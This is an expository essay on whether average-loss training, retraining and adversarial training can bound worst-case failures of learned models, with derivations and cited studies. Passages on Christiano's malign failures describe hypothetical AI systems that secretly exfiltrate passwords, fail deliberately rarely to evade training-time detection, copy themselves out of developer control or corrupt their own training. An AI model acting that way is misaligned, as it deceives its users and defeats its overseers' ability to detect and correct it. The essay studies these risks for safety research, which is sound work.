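# Whether average-case optimisation and adversarial training can control worst-case losses in learned models

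## Average loss and worst-case loss

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples, so that no programmer has to write out its rules. A spam filter, an image classifier and a chatbot each contain many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program gradually changes to reduce the model's errors. In nearly all cases, this means reducing the average error. That is the right aim for many products, such as a photo app, which can mislabel one picture in fifty and still be good. In other uses even one bad error is unacceptable, so the largest error the model can make matters most, and it can be huge even when the average is tiny.

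### Loss, average loss and the maximum

A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ assigns a penalty to the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a single example with input $x$ and right answer $y$. The simplest is the zero–one loss, which is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. Neural networks usually train on a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer.

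The input distribution $D$ specifies how often each example turns up. The average loss, which statisticians also call the expected loss or the risk, is the mean of the loss over that distribution:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody knows $D$. What a developer has is a sample of $n$ examples. Empirical risk minimisation picks the parameters with the lowest mean loss on that sample:

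$$\hat{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The method assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the model will later receive, as Holland and Tanabe (2023) explain in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*. Even then, the sample may be unrepresentative, so the usual theorem guarantees only that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model's average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. It does not bound the loss on any particular input.

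According to Holland and Tanabe, a model with a good average loss may still do badly on a rare class or an under-represented group of people, fail once the data change, or have no resilience to rare catastrophic events. They regard the mean as only one way to summarise a spread of losses, alongside the median, the variance and others, and attribute its dominance largely to convenience and precedent.

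The worst-case loss replaces the mean with a maximum over a stated collection of inputs, the allowed set $S$:

$$L_{\max}(\theta) = \max_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The maximum loss over a set of examples is never smaller than the mean, so an upper bound on the maximum also bounds the mean, but not vice versa. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, show that under the zero–one loss, a maximum below 1 over the training set means the model gets every training label right, while an average below 1 guarantees only one correct label, which is nearly worthless. With $m$ training examples, the average must be below $1/m$ to guarantee that there are no mistakes. If some choice of parameters fits every example perfectly, minimising either quantity leads to a perfect fit. In practice, training only approximately minimises either one, and the two approximate solutions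 can differ greatly.

Developers mostly minimise the average loss, and Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler give three reasons. First, it is easier to compute. The parameter change that would reduce the loss on a randomly chosen training example is an unbiased estimate of the right change for the average, so a program can train on a handful of examples at a time. This doesn't work for the maximum loss, because a random example is rarely the worst one. Second, eliminating the last training errors may not improve performance on new data at all. Third, minimising the maximum is fragile, because one mislabelled example can determine the whole solution. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler nonetheless defend it for data that mix typical scenarios with rare ones, where a learner that fits a few rare examples may also do well on unseen rare cases.

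However, their maximum covers only the training set. A model with zero loss on every training example can still fail on an input that differs slightly from those examples.

### What the worst case ranges over

For some allowed sets, minimising the worst-case loss is meaningless. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared error. A normal variable can take arbitrarily large values, so the worst-case loss is infinite for every estimate. A claim about worst-case loss is meaningful only if the allowed set is specified, and researchers specify it in at least four ways.

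The most ambitious choice is to allow every input the task permits. Daniel Ziegler, who led the adversarial training team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described such a project to Filan (2022) in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction, and the team wanted it never to introduce a new injury, whatever the preceding text. The injury stood in for some catastrophic act by a future system. An allowed set like this has no simple mathematical description, and in Ziegler's project only people could judge with authority whether a sentence counted as a failure.

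Most academic work on robustness uses a much smaller set: slight changes to one input. Image classifiers motivated it, because an alteration too faint for a person to notice can flip a network's answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observed that empirical risk minimisation often fails to produce models that withstand such alterations, and they proposed a different objective:

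$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $S$ contains the permitted changes $\delta$, which typically alter each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. The formula takes the maximum loss over the permitted changes to each image, then averages over images. If its value is close to zero, no permitted change fools the model, except perhaps on images of negligible total probability. If its value is low but not close to zero, permitted changes may still fool the model on a minority of images.

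A third choice is to take the worst case over groups of people or cases. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, a method that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, minimises the largest of the group losses:

$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid \text{group } g]$$

Suppose nearly all the circles in a training set are red and nearly all the squares are blue. A model that has learned colour instead of shape does well on average but fails on blue circles. If each combination of colour and shape is its own group, the failure shows up as a high loss in one group. But the loss within each group is still an average, so it can hide high losses on some of the group's examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that changing the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds,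 a benchmark of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, caused most of the existing methods tested to lose a notable amount of accuracy on their worst group.

The last choice is a set $\Gamma$ of possible distributions. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, look for the prediction rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\Gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

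This version connects the average with the maximum. If $\Gamma$ contains one distribution, the formula is the ordinary average loss. If it contains every possible weighting of $N$ examples, the worst weighting puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss, and the formula becomes the maximum. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021) uses this equivalence to treat the maximum as an extreme case of this approach. The hard part is choosing a set between these extremes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that too large a set yields an overly pessimistic model, fitted to distributions that nobody will encounter.

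All four cases require finding the maximum loss. An adversary is a person or program that searches the allowed set for inputs on which the model fails. The highest loss an adversary finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss because, as Mądry and colleagues note, one can never be certain that a given attack has found the most damaging input.

### One failure in a million

Suppose a model handles every input correctly except for one in a million, and that inputs arrive as independent random draws. Under the zero–one loss its average loss is 0.000001. Its worst-case loss is 1, the highest possible. Before release the developer tests it on 10,000 random inputs. The chance that the test turns up any failure at all is

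$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the developer sees a perfect score. The model then goes into service and receives ten million inputs. The expected number of failures is $10^{7} \times 10^{-6} = 10$, and the chance of getting through with none is below one in 20,000.

A larger test helps, but the developer needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and someone or something has to judge each output. When people do the judging, as in Ziegler's project, a test of this size is very expensive and would probably find only a few failures.

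The arithmetic also holds only if the inputs in use resemble those in testing. If the mix of inputs drifts towards the bad one, ten failures become a hundred or a thousand. If somebody discovers the bad input and sends it on purpose, the figure of one in a million no longer predicts how often the model will fail. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that arguments from average behaviour give little assurance when an attacker can force a model into a rare but unsafe state.

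### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether ten failures matter depends on how much harm each one does. AISI's agenda mentions a typo in a hospital discharge note as a minor failure and a recommendation of a hundredfold overdose as a severe one. The error rate could be the same in both cases.

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) uses this difference to define low-stakes situations in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Stakes are low when no handful of decisions can do much harm by itself, so that what counts is how well the system does on average over a long period. "Long" here means much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. In the formal version, $\rho$ bounds how much difference any one decision can make, and $k$ is the number of decisions made before training catches up with new data. Their product $\rho k$ bounds the damage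 the system can do before anyone corrects it, and stakes are low when $\rho k$ is small compared with the total value at stake.

Whether the definition is met depends at least as much on the model's surroundings as on the model. Faster retraining lowers $k$, and limits on what the system can access lower $\rho$. The definition also makes the demanding requirement that no AI system be able to corrupt its own training quickly or seize control of resources, because either would make the damage impossible to correct. Christiano argues that under these conditions developers can train on the decisions that actually come up and let the model adapt. He supports this by analogy with a regret bound, which limits a learner's total shortfall against a comparison model.

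The low-stakes assumption rules out sudden, irreversible errors, but it does not guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong there, one piece at a time, if people could not understand what the AI systems were doing.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) define a high-stakes setting as one in which catastrophically bad outcomes are possible, so that avoiding worst-case failures matters. AISI's examples are medicine, law, policy-making and automated AI research. In the last of these, one error might let a model copy itself out of its developer's control. Ziegler explained to Filan why a good training signal isn't enough to prevent such failures. Suppose developers could score every action perfectly, but only by running the system many times or consulting many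 people. They could do this in training, but it would be impractical for every action in deployment. The deployed model would then have to be right without that help every time, or nearly every time.

### Benign and malign failures

In 2018 Christiano divided worst-case failures into two kinds, benign and malign. A benign failure is due to incompetence. The system meets a situation it cannot handle and behaves erratically, or in a way that an outside attacker can exploit. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal nobody intended. For example, a coding assistant that writes nonsense in an unfamiliar programming language has failed benignly. The failure is malign if, on some rare input, the assistant writes excellent code that also sends the user's passwords to a stranger because it is pursuing an aim of its own.

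Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. They can be disastrous when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but they do not systematically push the world away from what people value. Malign failures do, and he hoped they were rarer and could be avoided even in the worst case. He admitted that the line between the two is blurry. For example, a system might predict a person's preferences and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight prediction error looks like incompetence, but it leads a capable search to a strategy the person does not want.

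The zero–one loss scores both kinds of failure as 1. Christiano's target needs a different loss, which is 1 when an overseer would judge the output catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and the aim is a maximum of zero. This is less demanding than never making a mistake, but it is still severe, because malign failures may be deliberately rare. Ziegler pointed out to Filan that a system with hidden aims could misbehave at random, at a rate low enough to escape notice in training but high enough to occur somewhere in wide deployment (one in a million, for example).

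Christiano called the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with present methods might prove impossible, if the empirical facts also turned out to be unfavourable. He argued that a powerful system that fails catastrophically may do irreversible damage before anyone can retrain it. An average-case guarantee on the training distribution still allows such a failure, either on unfamiliar inputs or, with small probability, on familiar ones. Developers would therefore need assurance that the system never fails too badly on any input, which standard training does not provide.

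He argued, however, that training builds competence only in the parts of a model that run during training. A malign failure needs competence, so it would have to use machinery that is already active on ordinary data, where someone inspecting the model might find it. He also called this argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

Two questions remain. The first is which bad outcomes become impossible when training lowers the average loss, which only become rare, and under what assumptions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) proves that, given enough data, empirical risk minimisation comes close to the best achievable worst-case loss if the problem has two properties, worst-case uniform convergence and worst-case robustness. The result depends almost entirely on these assumptions, and the paper describes direct optimisation of the worst case as intractable for extremely complex real-world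 problems. The second question is about adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs on which a model fails and train on what they find. Does this reduce the largest remaining loss, or only the loss on the kinds of failure they already know how to find?

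## What a low average loss implies about the worst input

Suppose a developer knows that a model's average loss is exactly $\varepsilon$, say one millionth. This average alone does not bound the worst-case loss. A bound requires some further fact about the inputs or the loss, and for the most useful facts, deriving it takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Bounds from the mean and the probabilities

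Losses are never negative, so the inputs with a loss of at least $t$ contribute at least $t$ times their total probability to the mean. Hence

$$\Pr[\ell \ge t] \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{t}$$

If a nonnegative loss has a mean of one millionth, Markov's inequality implies that the loss is 1 or more on at most one input in a million, and 100 or more on at most one in a hundred million. The inequality does not limit how large the worst loss can be. A model with a loss of $M$ on a fraction $\varepsilon/M$ of inputs and zero on the rest has a mean loss of exactly $\varepsilon$, however large $M$ is.

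Now suppose that every input in the allowed set has a probability of at least $p$. The worst input alone then contributes at least $p$ times its loss to the mean, so

$$L_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

This bound works well for a device with few possible inputs. If there are 1,000 possible inputs and each has a probability of at least one in 10,000, a mean loss of one millionth gives a worst-case loss of at most 0.01. Under the zero–one loss, that means the device makes no errors. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's condition for a perfect fit to $m$ training examples, an average loss below $1/m$, follows from the same bound when each example has probability $1/m$.

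If losses are non-negative, the loss on any input is at most the average loss divided by that input's probability. This bound is useless for free text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of twenty words, so at least one sequence has a probability of about $10^{-94}$ or less. Dividing any achievable average loss by such a small probability gives a bound too large to rule anything out.

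A third bound covers a change in the mix of inputs. Let $D$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the distribution in deployment, and suppose that no input is more than $B$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $D$. Replacing each probability in the deployment average with $B$ times its training value can only raise the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;\le\; B\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell] \;=\; B\varepsilon$$

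If a model fails on one in a million inputs, a shift with $B = 100$ can raise its failure rate to at most one in ten thousand, even if the shift moves all the extra probability onto the failures. But if someone finds one bad input $x$ and sends nothing else, $B$ is at least $1/D(x)$, and the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon/D(x)$, as in the previous bound. If $x$ could never have appeared in training, no finite $B$ exists.

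None of these inequalities determines which inputs have high loss. In its research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team makes this point about guarantees that a system succeeds on a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model can choose which cases it fails on.

### Adding smoothness

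If the loss cannot change quickly between similar inputs, inputs near a high peak must also have high loss, which raises the mean. We describe each input by $d$ parameters between 0 and 1, such as camera angle or brightness, so that the inputs fill a unit cube, and we assume that every point in the cube is equally likely. We measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any one parameter (the sup norm). We also assume that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that $\varepsilon \le L$.

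Let the worst-case loss be $M$, at the point $x^*$. Within a distance $r = M/(2L)$ of $x^*$, the loss is still at least $M/2$. Here $r$ cannot exceed 1, because a peak above $2L$ would keep the loss above $L$ everywhere and so push the mean above $L$. Even if $x^*$ sits in a corner, the points within distance $r$ fill a volume of at least $r^d$. Therefore

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{M}{2}\left(\frac{M}{2L}\right)^{d} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M \;\le\; 2\,(\varepsilon L^{d})^{1/(d+1)}$$

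This argument is slightly loose because it ignores everything below half the height of the peak. Integrating over the whole slope gives $M \le ((d+1)\,\varepsilon L^{d})^{1/(d+1)}$, provided the result is no larger than $L$. A loss shaped like a pyramid with its peak in one corner reaches this value exactly, so no tighter bound follows from the same assumptions. The table uses $L = 1$.

| Parameters $d$ | Simple bound, mean of $10^{-6}$ | Best possible bound, mean of $10^{-6}$ | Mean needed to guarantee a worst loss of 0.1 |
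|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0014 | 0.005 |
| 13 | 0.75 | 0.45 | $7 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 69 | 1.64 | 0.87 | $10^{-72}$ |

Two image tasks that researchers have searched for failures have 13 and 69 parameters, which is very few compared with photographs or text. With 69 parameters, the simple bound is 1.64, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1, and the best possible bound is hardly more useful. The assumption that $L = 1$ is also generous, because it lets the loss change by at most 1 across the entire cube. With $L = 10$ and 13 parameters, the loss can reach 1 even when its mean is $7 \times 10^{-15}$. $L$ is much larger than 10 for a classifier that changes its answer when an image changes too faintly for a person to notice.

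Such peaks appear even in one dimension. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network to copy a wavy curve from 1,000 evenly spread sample points. Its mean error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large.

Their main result is a lower bound on the data needed to rule out such peaks. The target is itself a ReLU network, a common kind of neural network, and the learner may query it at any points. To guarantee a small error at every input, for every target network of a given size, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of input variables $d$. For 15 input variables, seven layers, coefficients of at most 2 and an error of 1/1024, that number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Achieving a small mean squared error requires a number of samples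 that grows only polynomially with $d$.

The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, regardless of its computing power. But it concerns the hardest network in the class, and a learner that knows more about its target may need far fewer samples. For some other kinds of function, such as polynomials of limited degree in one variable, enough correct samples determine the function everywhere.

### What a clean test shows

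So far we have assumed that the developer knows $\varepsilon$. In practice the developer has only test results, often with no failures. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-q)^n$, or about $e^{-qn}$, which falls to 5% when $qn$ is about 3. So after $n$ random tests with no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$ (the rule of three).

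Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 0.03%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures over ten million inputs in service. Safety-critical industries aim for far lower rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by counting failures alone would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Some methods extrapolate from near misses to rarer failures, but they need assumptions that the rule of three does not. The rule also applies only to the tested distribution, and it does not limit how bad a failure can be.

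### Equal averages, different failures

The bounds allow two models to have the same average loss but very different bad inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens often in practice, with examples from images, medical records, genetics and language. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which of these models it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters.

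A simulated epidemic is a simple example. Early case numbers determine only how fast infections grow, which depends on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Many pairs of rates fit those numbers equally well but produce forecasts of the peak that differ by orders of magnitude. The equations were correct and the data were clean, but the data stopped before the peak.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images from the ImageNet collection, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A mismatch between training and use alone should have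 lowered every copy's accuracy by about the same amount, so the spread between copies is evidence of underspecification.

In a mathematical analysis of a simple network, each trained copy has its own weak direction. Shifting all the inputs slightly in one copy's weak direction can triple that copy's error while hardly affecting another copy with the same average loss. So one model's good performance on some inputs is poor evidence that another will do well on them, even when both came from the same code and data.

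Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, extended this to a second stage of training. They first trained 278 small language-model-style networks on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, again varying only the seed, and the final losses all fell within a 5% band. Each network then learned to compute the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest original loss were among the 15 that generalised best, which is about what a random pick would give. In a separate version, Yang and Park supplied the cities' true coordinates, and accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. The networks could therefore do the task when they had the right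 coordinates, but a low loss in the first stage did not ensure that they had learned them.

These are tiny networks trained on an artificial task, and larger language models look more stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found highly consistent behaviour across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models come to agree faster late in training, while the smaller ones never do. But agreement came sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones. Models can thus be nearly interchangeable on common text and still differ where data are sparse, which is also where an average loss is least informative.

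### Does scale shrink the tail?

Lowering the average loss solves only part of the worst-case problem. By Markov's inequality, a lower mean reduces the upper limit on how often large losses can occur, and scale does help on some stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues tested BiT, a larger image network trained on far more data than ResNet-50. It reached 55.5% accuracy on pixelated images, against ResNet-50's 19.7%. But accuracy still varied much more between copies of BiT on some altered images than on ordinary ones. On images with distorted contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, about twenty times the figure for the standard test.

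Forecasts of progress mostly rely on scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's average loss to its size, data and computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, cautions that these curves can miss failures because average loss may fall steadily while the model still fails disastrously in rare situations where safety is at stake.

A model that does well on average can also do badly on individual questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models do worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of the benchmark problems studied, and attributes this to overthinking. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed wrong and ambiguous answer keys from fifteen benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed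 some elementary arithmetic word problems. These failures had been hard to tell apart from apparent errors caused by bad answer keys. Newer models may well solve those problems, but a benchmark with noisy labels would not reliably show whether they do.

Models with similar error rates can differ in how often they make severe errors. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 openly available language models and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions. But by Wang's fitted slopes, each extra point of severity in the upper part of the scale made errors about 13 times rarer for Ministral and only about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. Using language models as judges, Wang found that 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. The headline count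 of 85 pairs relies on human ratings, which cover only 519 answers from 15 of the models.

Wang also argues that larger models have heavier tails, meaning that a greater share of their errors are severe. This claim is much less well supported, because the trend reverses when the cutoff for counting an error as part of the tail is fixed at a lower level, and it largely disappears on the judges' scores after adjustment for the error rate. The comparison between models with equal error rates is better evidence. It shows that a developer can't infer how severe a model's errors are from its error rate alone, but it doesn't show that making a model larger makes its tail heavier.

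The best case for optimism comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. In simulated airline customer service, the newest models were much less likely than older ones to break rules, for instance by charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. Accuracy also rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability, which combined consistency between runs, tolerance of rephrased instructions and faults, and well-judged confidence, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

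Rabanser and colleagues kept safety violations out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Their test, with five runs of each of the 26 customer-service tasks, is too small to rule out such an agent. Even with no violations in all 130 trials, the rule of three would only put the violation rate below about 2.3%. The real assurance is weaker because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

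A lower failure rate is useful, but increased use can offset it. A model that fails a tenth as often but handles ten times as many requests produces just as many failures. Under the zero–one loss, a low average rules out failure on a given input only if it is below the probability of that input. For a twenty-word request that almost nobody would write, this could require an error rate below $10^{-94}$, which no test could confirm.

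## Retraining on the inputs that arise in use

A developer who cannot test every input before release can keep training the model afterwards on the inputs it receives. If the developer does this and stakes are low in Christiano's sense, good average performance is enough. His *Low-stakes alignment* supports this with a bound on the total loss from the model's mistakes while it adapts.

### A bound on the total shortfall

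Online learning is the theory of learners that make decisions one after another and update as they go. It measures them by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison model on the same sequence:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on decision $t$, $\theta_t$ are the learner's parameters at that point, and $\theta^*$ is usually the best fixed choice in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero.

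Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, achieves this when the losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the loss curve never passes below the curve. After each decision the learner takes a step of size $\eta$ down the slope $g_t$ of the latest loss. Convexity ensures that the learner's excess loss on that decision is at most $g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$. If the slope never exceeds $G$, each step changes the squared distance to $\theta^*$ as follows:

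$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2 \le \|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) + \eta^2G^2$$

So a large excess loss brings the learner closer to $\theta^*$, and it can't keep getting closer for ever. If the allowed parameters lie within a region of diameter $D$, adding up all $T$ steps gives

$$R_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2} = GD\sqrt{T} \quad\text{for}\quad \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{T}}$$

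*Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) describes this rate as optimal in general, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that no algorithm can improve on order $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case.

An AI system's decisions can have consequences long after it makes them, so Christiano defines the loss in terms of expected total utility. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total utility if the system outputs $y$ at decision $t$ and behaves as an aligned model would from then on. As in the definition of low stakes, $\rho$ bounds the difference that one choice of $y$ can make to $U_t$, and $k$ is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. The goal is a total utility within order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ of what an aligned model would have achieved.

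Let $y_t$ be the actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one. Since $U_t$ already assumes aligned behaviour from the next decision on, $U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The intermediate terms then cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right] = U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T)$$

The right-hand side is the total loss from using this system instead of an aligned one throughout. The left-hand side is a sum of one-decision differences, each at most $\rho$, and a regret bound applies to such a sum. A bad decision whose effects last for years therefore counts once, when the system makes it.

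If the unstated constant is 1 and $\rho = 1$, a million decisions put at most a million units of utility at stake. With $k = 1$, the bound on the shortfall is about 1,000 units, or 0.1% of the stake. With $k = 1{,}000$, the bound is a million units, which is the whole stake, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only when $T$ exceeds $k^2$. With the same delay of $k = 1{,}000$, a hundred million decisions would bring the bound down to 10% of the stake.

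For convex losses, Christiano's formula overstates how much delay increases regret. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) reports that the best achievable regret under a fixed delay grows as $\sqrt{kT}$, and traces the result to a 2002 argument. The developer can achieve this rate by running $k$ separate learners in rotation, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each learner makes $T/k$ decisions with regret of about $\sqrt{T/k}$, so the $k$ learners together have regret of about $\sqrt{kT}$. In the example with $k=1{,}000$, that is about 31,600 units instead of a million.

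A faster rate does not help with one very large decision. Suppose 999,999 decisions have a stake of 1 and a single decision has a stake of a million. Then $\rho$ is a million, and even with $k=1$ the bound is a billion, although only about two million units are at stake in total. Retraining can't prevent a loss on the large decision, because the model learns from that loss only after it has happened.

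### Why the bound might hold for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the developer can compute $U_t$, but nobody can, because which of two outputs is better may depend on facts that take years to emerge. Christiano therefore aims only for the model to do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given present beliefs. Even this requires a scorer who judges new kinds of input correctly as soon as they appear. Retraining removes much of the model's need to generalise in advance, but not the scorer's. If the scores are systematically wrong, further training makes the model better at producing the wrong behaviour.

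Neural networks also have non-convex losses, so the proof above does not cover them. Christiano still expects a similar bound. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He also argues that any satisfactory alignment method already requires an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one of similar ability, and that this explanation would supply most of what the regret bound needs. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with this view, and he said he would change his mind if new evidence contradicted it.

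This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that training can find the aligned model, which is the hardest part. It also assumes that a network can recover from whatever it learned earlier, as a convex learner can always recover from a bad starting point. AISI cites some evidence that early training irreversibly shapes a network's later learning, and lists as an open question how quickly models forget safety constraints during continual fine-tuning. If they forget quickly, retraining on this month's inputs could undo good behaviour on a rare input from last year.

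### When one error is final

A system can have small regret and still be almost certain to cause a disaster. Suppose it makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and each mistake independently has a 1% chance of causing an irreparable catastrophe. The average added risk per decision is one in 100,000, but the chance that none of the mistakes causes a catastrophe is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000.

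Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore replace the sum of losses with a product. In each round the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. With $\pi^m$ as the mentor's policy, regret becomes the difference between the two overall chances of survival:

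$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The aim is for the expected value of this whole quantity to approach zero as $T$ grows, along with the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

A learner that could ask for help but knew nothing about how inputs relate to each other would have to ask constantly. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalisation*: the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Formally, for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

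$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

They prove that even this is not enough, because in the worst case any learner whose share of questions approaches zero has a regret that approaches 1, its maximum. In the proof, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into many short sections, each with its own safe action that is unrelated to its neighbours'. With a million inputs, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, a wrong action adds an average risk of only 0.000025. A learner whose questions cover 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of survival is about one in 77,000, while the mentor's is 1.

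The positive result needs one more assumption, that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version of this condition is a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many inputs the policies in the class can label in every possible way. That version also requires the inputs not to concentrate too heavily in any small region. (An alternative condition, finite Littlestone dimension, allows an opponent to choose every input.)

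The algorithm has two parts. The first is a standard method called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight and picks policies at random in proportion to their weights. At random intervals, the learner asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees, so mistakes become rare. In the second part, the learner asks for help unless it has a record of the mentor choosing the proposed action on a sufficiently similar input. Any remaining mistakes are then on familiar kinds of input, where local generalisation limits the loss.

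With $n$ input dimensions, the expected regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring factors that depend on the policy class and the spread of the inputs. As $T$ grows, the regret and the ratio of questions to $T$ both tend to zero, but very slowly unless $n$ is small. The table omits the logarithm and all constants, so its regret figures are optimistic.

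| Input dimensions $n$ | Regret after a million rounds | Questions in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 13 | 0.60 | 774,000 |
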